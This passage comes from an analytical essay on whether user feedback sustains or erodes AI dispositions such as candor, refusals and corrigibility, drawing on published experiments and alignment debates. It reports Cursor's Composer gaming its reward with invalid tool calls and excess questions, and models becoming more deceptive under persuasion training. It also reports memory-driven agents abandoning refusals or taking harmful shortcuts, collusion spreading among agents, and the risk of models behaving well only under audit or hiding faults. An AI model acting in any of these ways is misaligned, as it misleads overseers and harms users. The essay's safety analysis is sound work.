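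Safety scores fell too, by a similar amount in both heart-trained versions. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes scored proper refusals low. Meta relied on its separate safety reward to limit this, and found that a modest weight on hearts kept the loss of helpfulness small. The researchers also suggested rewarding hearts only when an answer is also helpful, a stricter remedy they had not tried.

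### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor's retraining of Composer, its coding model, is the clearest case of live feedback improving something useful. Jackson and colleagues reported that in live tests, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded about 10% faster.

These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them for its own product without sample sizes or margins of error. But an edit that stays in the code is probably a better sign of quality than a heart reaction, because the programmer has to run the code and will usually remove it if it fails, however pleasantly the model presented it. A measure that relies on early reactions would still miss faults that surface months later.

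Cursor also disclosed two ways in which Composer had exploited the reward. One involved tool calls, which are structured commands for actions such as reading a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid the penalty for failure by making one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns nothing. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

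In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some of the questions were presumably useful, since a programmer's request can be ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

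Jackson and colleagues argued that exploits are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users object and each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave a programmer with an unfinished task, but much less so for sycophancy, because the users who would have to object enjoy the flattery. Cursor discovered even the excess questions by monitoring the model's behavior, so a company that waits for complaints may miss exploits that only mildly annoy people.

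### Training on simulated audiences

Companies seldom publish experiments in which they let feedback damage a model, so researchers have studied such damage mostly in simulation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the retraining route with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, politician or story, a model wrote two versions of a text. Another AI model simulated twenty people with different biographies, who chose between the versions. The researchers then fine-tuned the first model, meaning they trained it further, on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, the first model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

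The training made the models somewhat more persuasive. In the best case, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the original model's, while Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved. The gain for Llama's sales pitches carried over to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

El and Zou then used another model to look for unwanted content. The table shows their results for the second method, converted from percentages to approximate counts out of the 1,024 texts in each test set.

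| Unwanted content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 9 | 13 | 23 | 27 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 58 | 74 | 52 | 66 |
| Populist campaign statements | 273 | 306 | 236 | 256 |
| Disinformation in posts | 17 | 49 | 80 | 57 |
| Posts encouraging harmful behavior | 16 | 19 | 10 | 14 |

The models' behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful. The widely quoted percentages can give the wrong impression. The 14% rise in misleading pitches for Llama amounts to about four more per thousand. The 189% rise in disinformation for Qwen is more serious, at about 32 more posts per thousand, but the same training led to about 23 fewer such posts per thousand for Llama.

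The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, education and income instead of biographies, misleading pitches and populist statements again increased, but on average, disinformation in campaigns did not change and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

Simulated customers may also be easier to mislead than real ones. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A simulated customer never receives the case, so it cannot return it and leave a bad review as a real customer can. El and Zou acknowledged that real users might penalize such inventions. Voters are less likely to penalize a false campaign statement, because they may never find out that it was false.

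### Agents that learn from experience

Feedback can also weaken a trained disposition without changing the model's weights. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that had learned to use a coding tool for mathematics. The researchers gave the models up to five easy problems, kept a record of their attempts and rewards in the prompt, and then tested them on hard problems.

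The model lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. It gained 1.2 units for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. So on an easy problem that it could solve either way, it did better without the tool. On a hard problem, it did better on average with the tool if the tool raised its chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

One trained model used the tool on 57% of hard problems with no history, but on only 17% after five easy problems. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%, below the untrained model's accuracy with the same history. The model had learned something true about easy problems and applied it to hard ones. This loss would presumably disappear if the history were removed, unlike a loss caused by retraining.

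Stored memory can have similar effects across tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent write down strategies from three rounds of software repair. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these notes, and 54.4% with them in its prompt. The notes came from ordinary programming work, so nobody had rewarded the agent for writing harmful code. A long list of advice on completing tasks may have made it more inclined to complete whatever task came next.

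The same researchers also tested how records of customer approval affect what agents do. They wrote 40 cases in which a shortcut had earned high ratings in the past but would now harm the customer or the business. In one case, an agent whose reassuring answers had been rated highly advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models, agents took the shortcut in about 72% of cases on average when they had the records, and never without them. Because the researchers chose records that made the shortcut tempting, the results show that misleading records can lead agents to act harmfully, but not how often this happens.

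In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. It behaved consistently until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before the change, it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. The researchers tested it with only ten requests at a time, so the exact timing is uncertain. Still, the change fits the idea that a single early reward can move a system from one stable pattern to another.

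A simple instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules helped. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and harmful shortcuts in the customer cases fell from about 72% to 51%. Neither rate returned to its original level. OpenAI had also noticed that users' stored memories sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

Selection had a comparable effect in another experiment by Shao and colleagues, who used an automatic method to search for the arrangement of steps that gave an agent the best scores on programming problems. The winning arrangement produced three answers and combined them. With it, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favored detailed answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful.

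Trained behavior sometimes persisted despite later experience. In a bargaining simulation by Han, Xiong and colleagues, eight agents argued over a number that some were told to push up and others to push down. Over six rounds, models without special training increasingly abandoned their roles, but a model trained to keep to its role did so consistently despite the other side's repeated attempts to persuade it.

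### Feedback or further training?

Any further training can disturb what a model learned before, so when a model behaves worse after training on user feedback, the feedback may not be the cause. Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained themselves on programming tasks the models invented, and all of them became less safe, even without users or explicitly harmful examples. A short course of safety training afterward raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the self-training.

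Meta's experiment handles this problem best, because its baseline version went through the same training without the reward for hearts. The extra goodbyes in the other two versions must therefore have come from that reward. The fall in helpfulness is harder to attribute, because giving more weight to hearts left a smaller share of the weight for helpfulness. The helpfulness score might have fallen somewhat even if users were no less likely to give hearts to helpful answers.

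The other retraining cases lack such a control. OpenAI changed several things at once, and Cursor did not report a comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks. El and Zou compared their trained models with the originals, but not with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the harm came from the audience's choices. Qwen's and Llama's posts showed opposite results for disinformation, so a single general effect of fine-tuning is unlikely to explain everything.

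With the weights fixed, further training can't have caused the change in behavior, but a longer prompt might have. A second experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* largely rules out prompt length. The researchers trained models not to collude with each other, then placed eight copies of a model in a game. Colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if enough others joined in and by 0.8 if too few did, while refusing left it unchanged. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and earned.

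When collusion needed only two or four agents, it spread over three rounds and overcame much of the training. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and it often fell almost to zero. The agents had equally long histories in both cases, and the main difference was whether collusion paid. In the easy games, its profits eroded the trained behavior. In the hard games, agents that followed their training kept their money, which helped to sustain that behavior.

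## What would count as an AI disposition that its environment sustains?

Before releasing a model, a developer would like to know whether the deployment setting will sustain what the model learned in training, like the hard collusion games, or erode it, like the easy ones. AI research has no agreed criterion, so the following definition is a proposal based on the behavioral trap. An environment sustains an AI disposition if, once the trainer's special rewards are gone, feedback during deployment returns the disposition to its previous level after small disturbances.

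The special rewards are rewards a developer adds to produce the disposition, such as extra points for candid answers. The level is how often the model acts on the disposition in situations where it applies. A disturbance is anything that shifts this level a little, such as an update meant to improve the model's arithmetic.

Persistence alone does not meet the definition. A chatbot with fixed weights may answer candidly 90% of the time for years, but if an update lowers the rate to 85%, nothing in ordinary use raises it again. If the environment sustained the chatbot's candor, ordinary use would bring the rate back toward 90%, much as a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back down.

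### How candor could erode or last

Suppose a chatbot can answer each question either candidly or flatteringly, and let p be the share of candid answers. Let d be candor's advantage in feedback, meaning the average reward for a candid answer minus the average reward for a flattering one. A simple model of how feedback changes the share is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)d

The left side is the rate at which p changes. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when nearly all answers are of one kind, because feedback then involves few comparisons between the two kinds. Biologists use the same equation for two types competing in a population.

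Suppose training has raised p to 0.9, the developer then stops rewarding candor, and users slightly favor flattery, so that d = −0.2. The equation implies that ln(p/(1 − p)) falls by 0.2 in each unit of time. It starts at about 2.2 and reaches zero, where p is 0.5, after about 11 units. If the developer had trained the chatbot until 99% of its answers were candid, flattery would start out ten times rarer, but the fall to 50% would take only about twice as long, or about 23 units.

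Now suppose users come to value candor as they see more of it, so that d = 0.4p − 0.2. Candor then has an advantage when more than half the answers are candid and a disadvantage below that.

| Time units | d = −0.2, from 90% | d = −0.2, from 99% | d = 0.4p − 0.2, from 90% | d = 0.4p − 0.2, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% | 90% | 40% |
| 5 | 77% | 97% | 96% | 34% |
| 11 | 50% | 92% | 99% | 24% |
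| 20 | 14% | 64% | almost 100% | 8% |

With these changing tastes, the environment sustains candor at a rate near 100%. If an update lowers the rate to 90%, feedback restores it, but if an update lowers it to 40%, the rate keeps falling toward zero. The nursery yard in the worked example had a similar threshold.

Under the policy gradient, the method Cursor used for its Tab model, stronger initial training makes a disposition fade more slowly but doesn't change where it ends up. In a one-parameter version, where p is the probability of the trained behavior, the rate of change includes the factor p(1 − p) twice, because a model seldom earns rewards for answers it seldom gives. A fall to 50% therefore takes about eight times as long from 99% as from 90%.

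We don't know whether users' tastes change this way. The experiments on sycophancy asked people about a single reply or conversation, so they can't show what someone prefers after a year of frank answers.

### Performative stability

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied a related idea in machine learning, that predictions can influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer will default and the bank charges her more interest, she becomes more likely to default. When the bank retrains the model, it uses data that the old model helped to create.

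Let θ be the model's weights, D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when the bank uses that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's loss, or error, on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In words, no other model has a lower average loss on the data that θ* brings about, so retraining on those data gives back the same model.

An example adapted from the paper shows how retraining can correct a disturbance. A school forecasts that each pupil in a group has a chance q of passing an exam. A hopeful forecast encourages them, so their real chance is 0.6 + 0.2q. If the school starts by forecasting 50%, then 70% pass. After retraining, it forecasts 70% and 74% pass, and the forecasts soon settle at 75%, which is also the share who pass. If an error then pushes the forecast up to 85%, each retraining removes four fifths of the remaining gap, bringing the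 forecast to 77% and then to 75.4%.

More generally, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the gap remaining after t rounds is at most ρ^t times the original gap. ρ is larger when people respond more strongly to a change in the model, and smaller when the loss rises more steeply around its minimum. If ρ is below 1, the model returns to a single stable point. In the school example, ρ is 0.2.

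Performative stability is weaker than the proposed definition, because a stable model can fail to recover from a disturbance. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case in which the only stable value is 0, but retraining from any other value alternates between 1 and −1 forever. There may also be no stable model at all. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a cutoff, and all of them pass, while the pupils above the cutoff get no help and fail. Retraining on these results would turn low forecasts into high ones and high forecasts into low ones. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that choosing at random among several models can be stable even when no single model is. For an AI company, the stable outcome might be a mix of versions with different habits.

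A model can also be stable without being good. In the first school example, a forecast of 83% would have a slightly lower average squared error than 75% because it would make passing more certain, but retraining would return the forecast to 75%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes worse cases, in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model. Similarly, a natural community can sustain delinquency as firmly as play.

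The convergence guarantee requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks don't have. It also assumes that people respond only to the current model, but a user may still distrust a chatbot that misled them last year. The theory therefore shows what to look for in a chatbot's feedback, but it doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge.

### Rewards that a trainer can safely drop

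Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of training reward that a developer can later remove without changing which behavior is best. The developer first assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that reflects how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait.

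Suppose a customer service agent has to find an order and then settle a complaint. The potential is 0 at the start, 5 once the agent has found the order and 0 at the end, and γ is 0.9. Finding the order earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Settling the complaint then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is −4.5 after discounting, so the two bonuses cancel out. The agent also gains nothing by losing the order and finding it again. The bonuses add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which course of action is best.

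Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the task, a developer can't be sure that a bonus of any other form will leave the best policy unchanged. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) emphasize that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, including when it runs out of time. Otherwise the customer service agent could find the order just as time runs out and keep the 4.5.

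*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for several common learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how much reward it can expect from each state. The bonus gives the agent a head start without changing its task.

A flat bonus for every candid answer is not potential-based, because no later penalty offsets it. If users favor flattery by 0.2 and the developer adds 0.3 for candor, candor is the better choice only while the bonus lasts. With a potential-based bonus, flattery would have been the better choice throughout. A developer can use the theorem to identify rewards that are safe to remove, but none of those rewards can make candor the better choice where users punish it.

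Leaving the best policy unchanged also does not guarantee that the agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent ideal potentials for crossing a 25-by-25 grid, but with badly chosen initial estimates, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. The theorem also assumes that the environment's own rewards stay fixed. If users' tastes depend on how candid the chatbot already is, a temporary bonus can push it past the 50% threshold, after which users' own feedback reinforces candor without the bonus.

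### Who would sustain five useful dispositions?

The table applies the definition to five dispositions developers commonly want. The entries are judgments about ordinary use, since nobody has measured most of them directly.

| Disposition | Who rewards it, and how soon | Who punishes it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Users who can check the result, within minutes or days | Hardly anyone |
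| Candor | Users whom it saves from a bad decision, after weeks or years | Users who hoped for agreement, at once |
| Admitting errors | Users who would have relied on the mistake, within minutes or never | Users who lose patience or trust, at once |
| Asking for clarification | Users who get what they meant, within minutes or hours | Users who wanted an immediate answer, within seconds |
| Refusing harmful requests | The people it protects, almost never | The person who asked, at once |

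Competence comes closest to meeting the definition, at least where users can check the work. If an update makes a coding model worse, programmers delete more of its code, and the next round of training on those deletions pushes the model back toward writing better code. When users can't check the work, as with advice on an unfamiliar area of law, their feedback may reward the model for sounding competent instead.

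Candor is a fence in Platt's sense, because its unpleasant consequences come before its benefits. Those benefits may also never reach the model. A woman whose business fails two years after a chatbot praised her plan is unlikely to go back and rate that conversation.

Feedback is more likely to support admitting errors when the errors would come to light anyway. In programming, a failed test often exposes a mistake within minutes, so a model that admits it first saves the user time. A wrong date in a history essay, however, may never be noticed. The effect also depends on how the developer uses the feedback. If a user clicks thumbs-down when the model admits a mistake, and the developer counts the rating against the latest message, training punishes the admission. The developer can avoid this by counting the rating against the message that contained the mistake.

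Feedback can support clarifying questions but may lead a model to ask too many or too few. If a question takes the user 10 seconds and a misunderstanding wastes five minutes, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of misunderstanding is above about 3%. A reward that ignores either delay will miss this balance. Cursor's Composer asked too many questions when its reward ignored the time they took, while Meta's models asked fewer after training on users' heart reactions.

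Refusing harmful requests has the least support. A man who wants help breaking into his former partner's email will dislike a refusal, and his former partner will never know that a chatbot protected her. Courts or regulators may punish a company whose model helps someone like him, but only in the few cases they learn about. Users also dislike refusals of harmless requests, with good reason, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which kind of request was refused.

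### Rating advice after the outcome

The benefit of candor is delayed, so one remedy is to collect feedback later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice influences the guess. Training on immediate ratings can therefore teach a model to raise people's hopes.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so they simulated the outcomes. Their chatbots advised simulated shoppers, who could not see the products' features and had to ask. After a shopper decided, another AI model showed whether the product met the shopper's needs. The shopper compared the quality of the service only after seeing this. The model did not base the outcome on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot could not improve the outcome by exaggerating.

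When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. A chatbot trained on later feedback told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored each outcome as −1 if the person bought a product that lacked a feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

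| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

When people rated the chatbots immediately, they scored the misleading one and the truthful one nearly the same. When they rated them after the outcome, they scored the truthful one more than a point higher. In the candor model, d went from about zero to clearly positive just because people rated later.

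The participants shopped to meet needs that the researchers had assigned, and the chatbots' replies came from a prepared set. The outcomes of real decisions are often harder to observe than a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences may need more elaborate simulation. The feedback will not reflect any harm that the simulation leaves out.

The method also depends on a developer who keeps running the simulations, so it has the same weakness as Horner's change to the boy's routine. Feedback from real outcomes would be more durable. A shop could feed its records of returned goods into training, or a chatbot could recruit feedback by asking a week later whether the purchase worked out. Neither would help with refusals, because the man who got into his former partner's email would still be satisfied a week later. To teach those, the feedback would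 have to include what happened to her.

### Permanent outside audits

Auditors can supply feedback on behalf of people who never use the model. Suppose users favor flattery by 0.2, and an auditor checks a share a of all answers and imposes a penalty c for each flattering one. Candor's advantage becomes

d = −0.2 + ac

An auditor who checks one answer in 100 needs a penalty of more than 20 for candor to be rewarded more than the alternative, while one who checks one in ten needs a penalty of just over 2. The audits have to be permanent, because if they end, d returns to −0.2 and candor begins to erode.

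A permanent audit is a contrived reinforcer that nobody withdraws. Whether it can satisfy the definition depends on who runs it. An audit that the developer can cancel when money is short is still one of the trainer's special rewards. It becomes part of the environment if an outside body runs it with its own funding and the legal authority to continue, much as a consultant's scheme can become a school's ordinary practice.

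Audits also create an incentive to behave well only when an auditor is watching. If a model can tell test questions from ordinary ones, penalizing it on tests will make it candid on tests. Auditors would do better to sample real conversations while protecting users' privacy. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient.

### Does corrigibility restore itself?

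Some researchers hope that corrigibility will need little outside support. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, for example by switching it off or retraining it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that it has a "broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same end state. In the second version of the candor model, every share above 50% lies in the basin that leads to full candor.

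Christiano argues that a corrigible AI with only a rough knowledge of its overseer's preferences will still know that the overseer would want its errors fixed. It will therefore help to fix them, and it will build successors that share the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted version, so small errors will shrink over time. He compared such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep leads back to the path, rather than on a balance beam.

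In this argument, the AI's own aims and the overseer's corrections pull it back toward corrigibility, and users' ratings play no part. Christiano called the argument informal and noted some important exceptions. Certain small changes to a mind could still destroy its corrigibility, and a model that learns to be corrigible may fail in unfamiliar situations. If an AI accepts correction only as a means to its own goals, a slight difference between those goals and the overseer's could make them adversaries.

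In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objects that correction works only on flaws someone can see. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find and still know little about how the ship will fare in an ocean storm ten years later. An AI that has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself will be in a very different situation from the one its developers tested it in. Training against a visible fault may also teach the AI to hide it, which removes the evidence developers would need to fix the cause.

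A reader replied that the AI might notice a problem as it begins and report it. People often stop believing in a habit long before they manage to drop it, and a similar delay in an AI would leave time for a warning. Gillen accepted that some changes could be gradual enough for this, but he expects many to be too fast or too messy to catch.

Wei Dai raises another difficulty in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). The overseer may have bad values or prefer advisers who flatter him. A corrigible AI would then serve a distorted aim, unless people tend to correct their own values over time. But if they do, that tendency might also help an AI that tries to learn human values directly, which weakens the case for preferring corrigibility.

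There is little evidence so far to test these arguments. The researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he noted that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. I find it fairly convincing that a corrigible AI would help repair faults it knows about. But Gillen's objection concerns faults that neither the AI nor its overseer has noticed, and Christiano's argument gives little reason to expect those to shrink.

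### Should safety depend on feedback at all?

If users punish refusals, a developer might conclude that user feedback should not shape refusals at all. We would not want a nurse's refusal to poison a patient to depend on how often people thanked her for it. Feedback can weaken a disposition as well as strengthen it, and a group of hostile users could deliberately reward the wrong answers. On this view, developers should keep user ratings out of safety training and back the model up with safeguards it cannot unlearn, such as a separate filter for dangerous requests.

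This view is largely right for refusals, but it leaves a problem that can be seen in the candor model. Shielding a disposition from feedback sets d to zero, so p no longer moves on its own, but it also no longer recovers when something else lowers it. If ten unrelated updates each lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, the rate ends up ten points lower, even though nobody rewarded the model for giving in. Such losses do occur. The models that trained themselves on programming tasks became less safe without any user feedback.

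A shielded disposition therefore needs a repair process that does not depend on what users like. Developers can test the refusal rate before every release and retrain the model if the rate has dropped. This is still feedback, but it comes from people who judge the harm to others. Competence and clarifying questions need less shielding because users' reactions are useful evidence about both.

### A withdrawal test for AI

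A withdrawal test can be much more conclusive for an AI than for a child, because a developer can copy a model and give each copy a different history. A teacher who stops praising a girl has only that girl to observe, and cannot know what would have happened if the praise had continued.

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to answer candidly 90% of the time. She makes several copies and continues the special rewards for candor in only one, to see what continued rewards would do. She trains some of the others on real users' feedback. She gives another the same amount of training but shuffles the ratings at random among the answers, to see how much further training alone changes candor.

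She also disturbs two of the copies that learn from users, briefly training one up to 95% and the other down to 85%. If both drift back toward 90%, the environment sustains candor at that level. If both fall, users' feedback is reducing it. If both rise, feedback supports more candor than the training produced. If each stays where she put it, the feedback has little effect, and the next disturbance will move the level again.

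The measurements have to be independent of the rewards, unlike some of those OpenAI relied on for its sycophantic update. Judges who do not know which copy they are reading could check for candor in a sample of ordinary conversations and in answers to test questions not used in training.

The candor model gives an idea of how long the test has to run. After two time units, the share of candid answers would fall from 90% to 86% if d is −0.2, and rise to about 93% if d is 0.4p − 0.2. A sample of 1,000 answers is enough to tell these apart, since chance moves such a score by about one percentage point. If d is only −0.02, the share would still be 89.6% after two time units, which looks like no change, and would take 20 units to fall to 86%.

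A live test of refusals would mean letting a possibly weakened model answer dangerous requests from real people. The developer would have to use simulated users instead and accept less certain results, as analysts accept less certainty when they decide against asking children to ignore a classmate.
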